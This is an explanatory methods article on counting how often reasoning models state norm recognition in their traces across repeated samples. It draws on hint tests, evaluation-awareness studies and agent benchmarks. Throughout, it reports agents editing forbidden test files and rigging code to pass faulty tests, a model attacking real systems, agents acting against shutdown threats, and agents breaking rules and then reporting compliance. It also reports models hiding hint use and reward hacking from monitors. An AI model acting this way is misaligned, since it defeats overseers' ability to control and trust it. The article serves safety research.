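# Estimating how often language models verbalize norm recognition across repeated samples

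## Why a statement in one reasoning trace has to be counted over many

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers or acts. This text is its reasoning trace, which many papers call the chain of thought. AI companies and outside researchers read traces because they can contain signs of trouble that don't appear in the final answer, such as a sentence in which the model writes that what it is about to do is against the rules.

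A norm is any rule, instruction or moral standard that applies to what the model is doing, such as an order to leave a file alone, a privacy policy, or the ordinary duty not to deceive a customer. Norm recognition occurs when the model registers that a norm applies and that a given act would break it. Verbalization is an unprompted statement in the trace that expresses this recognition. Recognition, if it happens, is internal to the model, but people can read and count verbalizations because they are text.

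In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave coding agents (models that write and run programs on their own) small programming tasks and told them not to modify the file of tests that checks the result. One agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, edited the file anyway. It had written in its trace that the ban "might be a standard instruction that's there for the normal case". The agent thus mentioned the norm and gave an excuse for setting it aside. If the researchers had run the same agent on the same task again, it might not have written that sentence.

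### One prompt, many traces

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. Because each token affects the probabilities of later ones, the same model and prompt can produce traces that differ widely after one early draw. Suppose the model has just identified a faulty test, and gives "But" a probability of 0.1 as the next word and "So" a probability of 0.6. A trace that gets "But" may continue with a reminder that the instructions forbid touching the tests, while a trace that gets "So" may go straight to the edit.

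One complete run of a model on a prompt is a sample, and it yields one trace and one answer or action. The quantity of interest for a single prompt is the prompt-level rate: the probability that one sample on that prompt verbalizes, under stated decoding settings, which are the settings that govern the random draw. Write $x$ for the prompt, $t$ for a possible trace made of tokens $t_1, t_2, \dots$, and $V$ for the set of all traces that contain the statement. Then

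$$p(x) = \sum_{t \in V} P(t \mid x), \qquad P(t \mid x) = \prod_i P(t_i \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

The second formula multiplies the probabilities of the successive draws, and the first adds up the results for every trace that contains the statement. Nobody can compute this sum, because the number of possible traces grows exponentially with their length. In practice, researchers run the prompt $n$ times, count the $k$ traces that contain the statement, and estimate the sum as $k/n$.

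*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single trace is an inadequate basis for interpreting a reasoning model, because the model defines a distribution of traces and each trace is only one sample from it. In one experiment, the small model Qwen3-8B read a résumé and decided whether to invite the candidate to an interview, 100 times for each prompt. On the eight prompts selected for further study, it answered yes in 46.3% of runs on average. Anyone who ran one of those prompts once would have seen a definite verdict and no sign that the next run might well reverse it. The researchers chose these eight because the answers varied, so the figure shows how large the variation can be but is little evidence of how large it usually is.

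The same thing has happened with a norm, and with more at stake. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reviewed several cybersecurity exercises in which its models had broken into real computer systems through an internet connection that should not have been open. One of them, an internal research model, eventually worked out that its target was real and stopped at once. Read alone, that transcript is reassuring. But when Anthropic restarted the model from points within the transcript, it went on attacking in most of the reruns, and the company now thinks the good ending may have been luck. (The reruns began partway through an attack, so they do not measure what the model would do from a fresh start.)

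### What the rate is for

A model may break a rule for at least two reasons. It may not have recognized that the rule applied, or it may have recognized this and broken the rule anyway. Clearer wording or a more capable model might fix the first problem, but neither is an obvious fix for the second.

*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into a test of workplace agents. In each of 35 scenarios, the agent comes across a threat to its own operation, goals, tools or resources, and an improper way to avert it. For instance, an insurance-claims agent learns that an employee whose expenses it is processing wants to shut it down. Zhang and colleagues ran ten models 25 times on every scenario. An LLM judge (a language model that reads and labels traces) then decided separately whether the agent had misbehaved and whether it had recognized that taking the opportunity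 would be inappropriate. When an agent misbehaves despite showing full understanding, Zhang and colleagues call this a value failure. When part of the understanding is missing, they suspect either a capability gap or a trace that leaves out what the model had registered.

The table gives their results for four of the models, as percentages of all samples. Each row adds up to slightly less than 100 because the judge labeled a few samples ambiguous.

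| Model | Misbehaved, with recognition | Misbehaved, without | Complied, with recognition | Complied, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.9 | 24.1 | 36.0 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.2 | 44.5 | 20.9 | 23.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 4.0 | 10.3 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 0.1 |

The two Gemini models misbehaved about equally often, in 62% and 55% of samples, but a count of bad actions alone would miss a difference between them. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed recognition in about three-fifths of its misbehaving samples and Gemini 3 Flash in fewer than one-fifth, which suggests different faults. GPT-5.4 mini mostly complied, but in two-thirds of its compliant samples (right-hand columns) the judge found no recognition that the alternative was improper. Some of its good conduct may therefore come from not noticing the opportunity to misbehave, which makes it weaker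 assurance than Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

These are not quite rates of verbalization as defined above, because the system prompt that Zhang and colleagues print for their office scenarios instructs the agent to explain its reasoning in full. An agent will probably state more with that instruction than without it.

"Did not notice" can also mean either that a model never saw the evidence of a harm or that it saw the evidence but did not recognize the harm. *SEAM* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, separates these two failures from each other and from failing to act on the recognition. In one set of runs, the agent always loaded the page with the decisive fact before deciding, so lack of exposure cannot explain why between 39% and 87% of runs, depending on where the fact appeared, still ended in the harmful action.

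A high rate of recognition also doesn't prove that a model is indifferent to rules. In the tasks that Ozer and Nti set, one of the five tests contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass them all. Five of the seven models cheated, in 467 episodes, mostly by making their code fit the faulty test. In 454 of those episodes, the agent's reasoning showed that it had recognized the contradiction. When Ozer and Nti added one sentence telling the agent to put the specification above any test that contradicted it and to report the conflict, cheating fell to zero in 280 further episodes. The agents had noticed the conflict but resolved it the wrong way. A rate of recognition narrows down the explanations for a failure, but choosing among the rest requires further experiments.

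### Hint tests

Most of what researchers know about counting statements in traces comes from two related kinds of study. The older is the hint test, in which researchers add a suggested answer to a question and, if the model follows the suggestion, check whether its trace mentions doing so.

In the best-known hint test, from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a model each multiple-choice question twice, once without a hint and once with one. If the model answered D without the hint and C with a hint pointing to C, they took the switch as evidence that the hint had influenced it, with a correction for switches that happen by chance. They then read the trace from the second run to see whether the model acknowledged the hint. This design is better than reading traces alone because the experimenters know from the model's behaviour that there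 was something to acknowledge.

Their hints were of six kinds. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, who reused the scheme, lists them:

- an expert's opinion, such as a Stanford professor's;
- a claim that the model itself had given this answer before;
- a visual pattern that marks out one option;
- data tags around the question that include an answer key;
- leaked information about how an automatic grader will mark the question, which Chen and colleagues presented as a snippet of the grader's code;
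- an answer that comes from unauthorized access to a system.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported that, averaged over the kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. They also trained models to exploit hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models learned to do so on more than 99% of prompts, but mentioned it less than 2% of the time in most test settings.

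Both models date from early 2025, so their figures are out of date. Young's later study covered twelve open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models. DeepSeek R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly double the earlier figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgment. If that is right, much of the gap is unrelated to the model's candour, and neither rate is very informative unless it is reported with the wording of the hint and the instructions to the judge.

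Young ran each question in a hint test once with each hint, so the resulting rates are averages over many questions and don't show how the model would respond to any one question on a second run. In another hint test, Macar and colleagues had their model answer every question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without, which let them estimate a rate for a single prompt.

### Counts of evaluation awareness

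The other kind of study concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Evaluators worry about it because a model that behaves well only when tested will pass and then misbehave in use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to measure it, in which an LLM judge scans traces for explicit statements of recognition. The experimenters count these statements across samples, without a planted cue or a comparison run.

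*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) took 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, sampled each three times on each of six open-weight models, and had a judge score every output from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its strategy to the test). Olmo3-32B had the highest rate of scores above 0, at 6.1% of its 3,000 outputs. Nemotron3-49B scored above 0 in 0.17%, or five outputs. At rates this low, a single trace is nearly useless for estimating the rate, because it will almost always show no awareness whether the true rate is 6% or a small fraction of 1%. Three samples per prompt can support an average over the whole set but reveal very little about any one prompt.

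### From hints and tests to norms

The sampling and counting methods in these studies carry over to norms without much trouble, but the rates may not, because hints and tests are not themselves norms. A hint that gives a professor's opinion doesn't prohibit anything, and a model that writes "this looks like a benchmark question" has not said that any action would be wrong.

Two of the six hints do come close to testing norm recognition, since using a leaked grading key or an answer from a system one had no right to enter would break ordinary exam rules. But a model can acknowledge such a hint in its trace ("the database gives C") without mentioning impropriety, and a hint test would still count it. The wording that Anthropic quotes for the unauthorized-access hint also lets the model decide whether to use the information rather than prohibiting its use.

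The results for these hints are also mixed. On the class of prompts that includes unauthorized access, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 41% of the time, well above its average, while DeepSeek R1 did so only 19% of the time, well below its own. In Young's larger set of models, the two rule-breaking hints were acknowledged most often, at 77.7% for the grader and 79.4% for unauthorized access, compared with 35.5% for the claim about the model's own earlier answer. Young's explicit wording may account for part of the higher rates for rule-breaking hints, and DeepSeek R1's 19% is a reason not to assume that the pattern holds for every model and phrasing.

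### A running example

The experiment by Ozer and Nti is close to what a study of norm verbalization would need, but it differs in two ways. Their judges looked for recognition of the conflict between test and specification, not of the ban on editing the test file, a ban that agents broke in only 27 episodes. Each model was also run only once on each task under each condition, so there are no repeated samples for any prompt.

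In an invented example, a research team gives coding agents 40 prompts, each of which sets a programming task and tells the agent not to edit the tests. The team samples every prompt 25 times, which makes 1,000 traces, and has an LLM judge read them all. The team wants to know the prompt-level rate for particular tasks and the population rate, which is the average of the prompt-level rates over the kind of task that the 40 prompts represent. The judge flags 60 traces as stating that editing the tests is forbidden, with 5 on each of 12 prompts and none on the other 28.

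## What a trace must say to count as recognizing a norm

In the running example, an LLM judge flagged 60 of 1,000 traces. That number depends on both how the agents behaved and what the team told the judge to look for. An agent that has found a faulty test can write many things related to the ban on editing tests, and a judge that counts all of them will report a higher rate than one that counts only plain admissions. The team should settle its coding rule (the written criterion for whether a trace counts) before it sees any results, so that it can't pick whichever rule gives the rate it hoped for.

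### Five kinds of statement

The table gives five invented sentences that an agent might write before changing the expected value in a faulty test, and applies three coding rules to each. The mention rule counts any trace that refers to the norm. The breach rule counts a trace only if it states that an act the agent is considering would break the norm. The dependence rule counts a trace only if the agent treats the norm as a reason for or against acting.

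| What the agent does | Invented sentence | Mention | Breach | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the relevant fact | "The wrong value is in the test file, not in my function." | No | No | No |
| States the rule | "The instructions say not to edit the tests." | Yes | No | No |
| Says the planned act would break it | "Changing this value would break the rule about the tests." | Yes | Yes | No |
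| Gives the rule as a reason | "I can't change this value because the tests are off limits, so I'll report the fault." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shows unease | "Something about this change bothers me." | No | No | No |

The first sentence has no real counterpart in a hint test, where mentioning the fact (a professor suggested C) is the same as mentioning the hint. With a norm, the model has to connect a fact to a rule, and it may fail to. The last sentence is too vague to count under any of the three rules, because the agent might be uneasy about the ban or about the quality of its code, and a judge could only guess which.

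The distinction between the second and third sentences matters most for this team because its prompts contain the ban. An agent may begin by copying out its requirements ("keep the function name, add no packages, leave the tests alone") and then edit the tests forty lines later without mentioning the ban again. The copied text shows that the agent took in the instruction, but not that it connected the instruction with the edit.

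Norm recognition includes noticing that a given act would break the norm, so only the breach rule fits the definition. The judge in *AM-Bench* applied a similar standard.

A dependence rule suits norms less well than hints. In a hint test, the researchers know that the hint influenced the answer, so it makes sense to check whether the model reports that influence. An agent that breaks a norm has not let the norm guide it. If it writes "this breaks the rule, but nobody will check", a strict dependence rule excludes the trace, even though that sentence is among the most worrying a trace could contain. A softer version would also count agents that weigh the norm as a reason against acting and then override it. Whether an agent does this is useful to know, but it works better as a second label than as the condition for counting a trace.

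The team therefore tells its judge to flag a trace only if the agent writes that editing the tests is forbidden and is referring to an edit it is considering. The 60 flagged traces meet that standard. A rule that counted any mention of the prohibition would flag the same 60 and probably others.

### Mention against dependence in hint tests

Hint tests show directly how much such a choice can matter. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces as *Lie to Me*. In each trace, one of twelve open-weight models had switched its answer to match a hint. The first classifier searched for 38 keyword patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of traces. The second, a pipeline, used the same patterns, then passed every unmatched trace to three LLM judges who decided by majority, and found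 an acknowledgment in 82.6%. The third, a single Claude Sonnet 4 judge, had to decide whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, and not just whether the model had mentioned it in passing. It found that the hint had served as a reason in 69.7%.

The disagreement varied greatly with the kind of hint. The table compares the pipeline with Sonnet. (Young's keyword rates by kind of hint average to about 82%, which doesn't match the overall 74.4%, so they are a poor basis for comparison.)

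| Hint | Pipeline | Sonnet | Gap in points | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's opinion (sycophancy) | 97.3% | 53.9% | 43.4 | 0.06 |
| Model's own earlier answer (consistency) | 68.6% | 35.5% | 33.1 | 0.11 |
| Answer key in data tags (metadata) | 60.4% | 69.9% | −9.5 | 0.36 |
| Unauthorized access | 88.4% | 79.4% | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| Leaked grading information (grader) | 80.6% | 77.7% | 2.9 | 0.42 |

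Kappa, in the last column, measures how far two classifiers agree on individual traces beyond what chance would produce. Let $p_o$ be the share of traces on which they agree, and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree if each assigned its labels at random while keeping its own overall rate. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On the expert-opinion hints, the pipeline and Sonnet agreed on 56.5% of traces. But the pipeline labeled 97% of the traces "yes" and Sonnet labeled 54% "yes", so they would agree by chance on about $0.97 \times 0.54 + 0.03 \times 0.46$, or 54%. Kappa is therefore only 0.06.

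On the expert-opinion hints, the pipeline alone counted 883 traces and Sonnet alone counted 2, whereas random labeling errors would produce disputes in both directions. These hints account for two-thirds of the overall gap between the two classifiers. In a typical example from Young, the model notes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and writes that it also arrives at B. The keyword search finds a mention of the professor. Sonnet, which had to judge whether the answer depended on the hint, treated the chemistry as the reason and the professor as incidental. Both labels are correct under their own definitions. The examples make this difference in definitions the more likely explanation for the one-sided split, but a judge with a consistent bias could also produce it, and Young had no human labels to rule that out.

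With the data-tag hints, the definitions also differed on how indirect a mention may be. Sonnet counted a remark about the "expected format" of the answer as a reference to the tags, but the keyword search did not match it, so Sonnet's rate was higher here.

For grader hints, the two classifiers gave similar rates but disagreed on 543 of 2,829 traces. The rates were close because most of the disagreements canceled out, with 313 in one direction and 230 in the other. A small gap between rates therefore doesn't show that two coding rules pick out the same traces.

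The choice of classifier also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve under the pipeline, at 98.9%, and seventh under Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young recommends applying at least two classifiers to the same traces and reporting the range.

A finer set of labels would help as well. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, slipped cues such as "I personally would prefer to save" one group into forced moral choices, and then asked the model whether anything had tried to influence it. Their judge distinguished answers that identified the cue and admitted its effect from answers that identified the cue and denied any effect. When a cue had significantly shifted choices in the opposite direction to the one intended, 78% of the answers identified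 it and denied that it had mattered. A mention rule would count those answers as acknowledgments and a dependence rule would not, and either way the denial would disappear from the record. (The models were answering a direct question, so none of this is verbalization.)

It is uncertain how much of this applies to norms. The gaps were smaller, at 2.9 and 9.0 points, for the two hints that involve rule-breaking, but acknowledging such a hint is not the same as recognizing a breach.

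### Kinds and degrees of evaluation awareness

Researchers who count evaluation awareness must make similar distinctions. Donnelly and colleagues had their judge give every trace two independent labels. One records whether the model treats the prompt as resembling, or coming from, a test or benchmark, as in "This looks like a benchmark question." The other records whether the model infers that the user's purpose is to evaluate it, as in a remark that the user is probing whether the model follows its safety policy. Each of these examples gets only the label it illustrates.

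These labels appeared at very different rates. Donnelly and colleagues started from Qwen3.5-27B. When it answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, 34.5% of its traces identified a test question and none attributed a testing purpose to the user. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the figures were 0.5% and 14.0%. Labels for norm recognition should likewise separate an agent's description of its prompt ("the instructions protect the tests") from a conclusion about its own conduct ("this edit isn't allowed").

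Other researchers grade awareness by degree, so the rate depends on the cut-off. Heidari and colleagues scored 6.1% of Olmo3-32B's outputs above 0, but almost all of these scored 1, for weak or ambiguous awareness. Only 0.13% of outputs, or 4 in 3,000, scored higher, so requiring explicit awareness would have made the rate more than forty times lower. All 4 scored 3, for adapting strategy to the test, and none scored 2, for explicit awareness. Adapting to a test is a different behavior from stating that there is one, so it is questionable whether the scale measures a single quantity. A scale for norms would have the same flaw if it ranked obeying a rule above stating it.

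Much of a good judge prompt lists what does not count. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reprints the prompt for EvalAwareBench, a benchmark that adds cues of testing to harmful requests. Under this prompt, the judge should not count a model that merely acknowledges the task, describes its own capabilities, refers to formatting instructions, or wonders what the user wants. Such phrases are common in ordinary reasoning, and counting them would inflate the rate. A norm study needs its own list of exclusions, which should include copied requirements and vague unease.

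A norm study can't simply borrow a list, though. For their main experiments, Feng and colleagues wrote a separate prompt that tells the judge to ignore decisions to refuse and comments on ethics, legality or policy. Those exclusions make sense for evaluation awareness, but they would remove most of what a norm study is meant to find.

### Admitted violations in agent benchmarks

Some agent benchmarks do code traces for norms. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents in simulated organizations tasks that they could not complete without breaking a rule. One task was to pay out a research grant that lacked a required signature. In some versions the rule was in an internal document that the agent had to read, and in others the user stated it. In a condition called persistence, the software also instructed the agent to finish the task and made it resume if it stopped early.

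A program checked whether the agent had broken the rule. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then read a sample of 358 transcripts and recorded whether the agent had written the rule down before its decision and whether it had weighed the conflict in writing. In 87 of 98 sampled violations of document rules (89%), the agent had written the rule down first. In 75% of all 178 sampled violations, it had weighed the conflict in writing. The sample came only from tasks on which the same model broke the rule with persistence but followed it without persistence, so these rates describe only the violations that persistence added.

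Neither item is quite a breach rule. In 37 of the 178 violations, the agent ran the command as a trial or by mistake, and in others it misidentified the thing the rule protected. In these cases, the agent may have written out the full rule without realizing that the command would break it.

Weighing a rule in writing didn't indicate that an agent would keep it, either. Agents did so in 61% of the sampled runs in which they stopped and kept the rule, and in 75% of those in which they broke it. The difference doesn't show that deliberation leads to rule-breaking, because runs in which agents persisted were also much longer (a median of 16,000 output tokens against 5,700) and left more room to deliberate. Weighing was also harder to label consistently. When the judge coded 21 runs twice, its labels for whether the agent had written the rule down matched in all 21, but its labels for whether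 the agent had weighed the conflict matched in only 19.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) defines a "self-aware misalignment rate" as the share of misaligned runs in which the same model, when queried separately as a judge, identifies its own actions as unethical. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so for 31 of its 35 misaligned runs and Llama 4 Maverick for 8 of 12. This rate is easy to confuse with verbalization, but it measures whether a model condemns its actions when asked, not whether it raised the matter unprompted while acting. The rate could be high even if no trace mentioned ethics.

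*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), an audit of passes that agents had not earned, has an awareness requirement. Where it applies, a case counts as a violation only if there is direct evidence that the agent noticed the relevant failure or mismatch. This sensibly guards against accusing an agent of cheating on thin evidence. But nobody could use the resulting list to estimate how often violating agents recognize what they are doing, because the rate would be 100% by construction.

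### Hard cases

Some statements do not fit neatly into any row of the first table. If a team leaves these to the judge's discretion, it will not know what its rate means.

An agent may quote a rule and then reinterpret it: "The ban is there to protect working tests, and this one is broken, so fixing it is fine." The DeepSeek agent that edited the test file in Ozer and Nti's experiment reasoned much like this. So did an agent in Lee and colleagues' grant task. The payment tool had an exception path that the written procedure reserved for payments the bank had returned. The agent noted this condition in a sentence beginning with "But", then used the path anyway. The "But" suggests it saw the mismatch, yet it did not write that the payment would break the rule.

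A mention rule counts both traces, while a strict breach rule counts neither. An agent may write the same words whether it believes its reinterpretation, and so has not recognized a breach, or is making an excuse for a breach it has recognized. It is therefore best to give these traces their own label, such as "stated and set aside", and report their share separately. That share may be large, since the agent claimed that an exception applied as a reason for 30% of the violations that Lee and colleagues sampled.

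For the same reason, a norm study should not copy the retraction rule from Donnelly and colleagues, who told their judge not to count a trace if the model first writes that it may be in a test and later rejects the idea. That rule works for a belief about the prompt, since the model may have corrected a mistake. But when an agent writes that an edit is forbidden and then reverses that judgment, the reversal may be the most informative part of the trace.

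An agent that alternates between reasoning and acting may recognize a norm only after breaking it. For example, it may write "I've updated the expected value. Wait, I wasn't supposed to touch the tests." This shows recognition, but not that the agent broke the rule knowingly. A team should count the statement if it wants to know whether agents ever notice the ban, but not if it is studying deliberate violations. The simplest solution is to record whether the first qualifying statement came before or after the violation.

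Studies differ in how they count hedged statements. Donnelly and colleagues count a tentative suspicion as long as the model doesn't withdraw it. Feng and colleagues let their judge answer "Maybe", but include only "Yes" in the rate. Heidari and colleagues tell their judge to choose the lower category when in doubt. "This might not be allowed" would count for Donnelly and colleagues but probably not for Feng and colleagues. In a coding task it is also ambiguous, since "allowed" could refer to file permissions. A workable breach rule counts a hedge if the trace makes clear which act and which norm it concerns, and marks it as hedged so that readers can see the rate with and without such cases. A conditional such as "if the ban covers data files, I can't change this one" needs more caution, because the agent has left open whether the norm applies.

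The team also has to specify which text it will search. *Lie to Me* used a keyword search and found that models acknowledged hints in their reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in their answer text in only about 28.6%. An agent's closing report is also a poor substitute for its trace. In the sample Lee and colleagues examined, Gemma 4 26B wrote in 12 of its 20 reports on violations that it had complied.

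### Reasoning that never reaches the right verdict

An agent that reinterprets a rule has at least written the rule in its trace. Moral standards are often not in the prompt, and an agent's reasoning about them may go wrong before it writes anything a judge could count as recognizing the norm.

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models factual and moral questions with two possible answers, then repeated each question with a note claiming that experts, or most respondents, favored one option. They collected 500 traces in which a model that had first given the benchmark's answer switched to the wrong one recommended in the note. GPT-4o-mini sorted these traces into four categories, and nearly all fell into two. In "reason-answer dissociation", the reasoning reaches the right verdict but the final answer contradicts it. In "flawed reasoning", the model builds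 the note's suggestion into its argument and never states the right verdict. For example, one model reasoned that staying up late to help one's boss is commonly accepted and therefore morally acceptable.

In the moral cases, dissociation made up 16.0% of traces on average and flawed reasoning 81.6%. In the factual cases, the figures were 34.8% and 62.8%. Dissociation is closer to an admitted breach, because the trace contains a verdict that the model then acts against. Traces with flawed reasoning may use a lot of moral vocabulary, so a loose mention rule would count them, but a breach rule would not.

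The percentages deserve little weight outside this experiment. The prompt limited the models to one or two short sentences of reasoning, which left hardly any room to state a verdict and then retract it. Before they saw any note, the models matched the benchmark's moral labels only 50.3% of the time, about as often as guessing would, so many of the right answers they abandoned may have been luck. Also, the right verdict is sometimes that an act is acceptable, and then there is no breach to recognize.

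The contrast between this 16.0% and the 89% in *Unfinished-Bench* also doesn't show that models acknowledge workplace rules more readily than moral ones. Lee and colleagues counted agents that had written a rule down, often after reading it in a document, while Kim and Flanigan counted models that had worked out the right verdict themselves. Comparing the two kinds of norm would require applying the same breach rule to both sets of traces.

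## Which traces belong in the denominator

The team in the running example has 60 flagged traces out of 1,000. It also found that the agents edited the tests in 200 of the 1,000 traces, including only 15 of the flagged ones. In the other 45 flagged traces, the agent wrote that the edit was forbidden and left the tests alone. The team can correctly calculate rates of 6%, 7.5%, 20%, 25% and 30% from these counts, so a report that gives only "the verbalization rate" is ambiguous.

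### Five rates from one set of labels

As before, $V$ is the set of traces that contain the statement. Let $B$ be the set of traces in which the agent breaks the norm.

| Question | Formula | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the agent state the ban on one given prompt? (prompt-level rate) | $p(x) = P(V \mid x)$ | 5/25 = 20% on 12 prompts, 0% on 28 |
| How often does it do so on tasks of this kind? (population rate) | $\bar p = \mathbb{E}_x[p(x)]$ | 60/1,000 = 6% |
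| When it edits the tests, how often has it stated the ban? | $P(V \mid B)$ | 15/200 = 7.5% |
| When it states the ban, how often does it edit anyway? | $P(B \mid V)$ | 15/60 = 25% |
| How likely is at least one statement in $k$ samples of a prompt? | $1 - (1 - p(x))^k$ | with all 25 samples, 12 of 40 prompts = 30% |

The 6% is both the share of all traces and the average of the 40 prompt-level rates only because the team sampled every prompt equally often. The 7.5% weights each prompt by the number of runs in which the agent edited the tests, so a prompt with 20 such runs counts 20 times as much as a prompt with one, and a prompt with none doesn't count at all.

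Comparing edit rates in flagged and unflagged traces is informative only within prompts. Across all prompts, agents edited the tests in 25% of flagged traces and in 185 of 940 unflagged ones (20%), which seems to suggest that stating the ban does nothing to prevent an edit. But if 150 of the 200 edits fell on the 12 prompts that produced all the flags, perhaps because their tests were the most obviously faulty, then on those prompts agents would have edited the tests in 25% of flagged traces and in 135 of 240 unflagged ones (56%).

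These rates also diverge in real results. The table below shows three of them, recalculated from the *AM-Bench* figures given earlier, with recognition replacing verbalization and misbehavior counted as the violation.

| Model | Recognition, all samples | Recognition, misbehaving samples | Misbehavior, recognizing samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 61% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31% | 19% | 33% |
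| GPT-5.4 mini | 31% | 28% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.7% | 100% | 0.2% |

Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini showed recognition equally often, but Gemini 3 Flash was more than twice as likely to misbehave when it showed recognition. Claude Sonnet 4.6's 100% is based on about two misbehaving samples, so it is nearly useless as an estimate. Readers can see this only if a study publishes the counts behind its rates, ideally for each prompt.

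Some runs fit neither category because the agent reaches its token limit before it acts. Dhoot's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026) had this problem when measuring how much accuracy improves if a model can reason before decoding a hint. On one kind of puzzle, Gemini 3.5 Flash often ran out of tokens while reasoning, and scoring those runs as wrong instead of excluding them turned the gain into a loss. A norm study can include unfinished runs when calculating the 6%, since their traces may well contain the statement, but must exclude them from any rate that depends on what the agent did.

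### What selecting on the violation leaves out

Someone who wants to catch violations will care most about $P(V \mid B)$. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) point out in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* that this rate equals the recall (the share of violations caught) of a monitor that raises an alarm whenever a trace states the violation. In the running example, this monitor would catch 15 of 200 edits and also raise 45 alarms over agents that obeyed.

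The same rate is a poor measure of how often agents recognize a norm, because it excludes traces in which the agent states the rule and then follows it. Suppose the developer trains the agent until it always stops after stating the ban, and nothing else changes. The agent still states the ban in 60 traces, but the 15 edits in those traces no longer occur. None of the remaining 185 edits follows a statement of the ban, so $P(V \mid B)$ falls from 7.5% to zero, even though the agent states the ban as often as before and behaves better.

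Hint tests are designed to select traces by their outcome. Young classified only the traces in which the model had switched to the hinted answer, about a third of the 29,880 runs with text hints. This excluded any trace in which the model wrote "the professor says B, but that can't be right" and kept its own answer. The other two-thirds would show how often models remark on a hint at all, but nobody labeled them.

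The selection can also include cases where the model had nothing to state. Biddulph and Carroll used reinforcement learning (training that rewards chosen outcomes) to make a model exploit flaws in the scoring of its tasks. In one task, the scoring rewarded a wrong answer that a hint pointed to, and they counted any such answer as an exploit. Versions of the model that rarely exploited the flaws also verbalized their exploits less often. Biddulph and Carroll expected this, since such a model "may only hack by coincidence", by getting the question wrong and happening to choose the hinted option. An agent can also break a norm by accident, for instance by running a formatting tool that rewrites every file in the project, including the tests. Including such cases lowers $P(V \mid B)$ without showing that the agent withheld anything.

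A further rate avoids some of these problems by counting silent violations as a share of all traces:

$$P(B \text{ and not } V) = \bigl(1 - P(V \mid B)\bigr)\, P(B).$$

For the team, this rate is $0.925 \times 0.2$, or 18.5%. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, made the equivalent rate their main measure in a hint test because it gives the share of responses that a monitor would miss. They trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B to admit a hint's influence and another to ignore hints, then used reinforcement learning to reward both for following hints to wrong answers.

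Before reinforcement learning, the model trained to admit influence verbalized it in 43% of the cases where a hint had swayed it, compared with 4% for the model trained to ignore hints. As a share of all responses, however, silent hint-following was more common in the first model (6%) than in the second (2.5%), because the second seldom followed hints. Reinforcement learning then drove both models to follow hints more than 99% of the time. Silent hint-following stayed at 6% of responses in the first model and rose to 99% in the second. The verbalization rate among hint-swayed responses had better predicted how the models would behave once they had a strong incentive to follow hints, although the rate of silent hint-following among all responses more accurately described their behavior before that training.

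Dhoot found a similar split across eleven models, which a single combined figure would hide. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but was mid-range in concealing that it had done so, while GPT-5.5 concealed the most and followed hints only moderately often.

Conditioning on violations becomes riskier as they become rarer. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), the AI evaluation organization METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the hints it was given more than 85% of the time. The few runs in which it used those hints may be unusual. METR suggests, for example, that a model might use a hint mainly when it is also inclined to hide things, since developers discourage both. METR therefore wrote a prompt that pushed the Claude models to use hints at least 95% of the time, which reduced the selection effect but made the setting less natural.

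### Switches that would have happened anyway

In a norm study, researchers can see whether an agent edited the tests, but in a hint study they infer the hint's influence from a switch in the model's answer. Some switches happen by chance. In those cases the hint had no influence for the model to acknowledge, but researchers still count a trace that doesn't mention the hint as a failure to acknowledge it.

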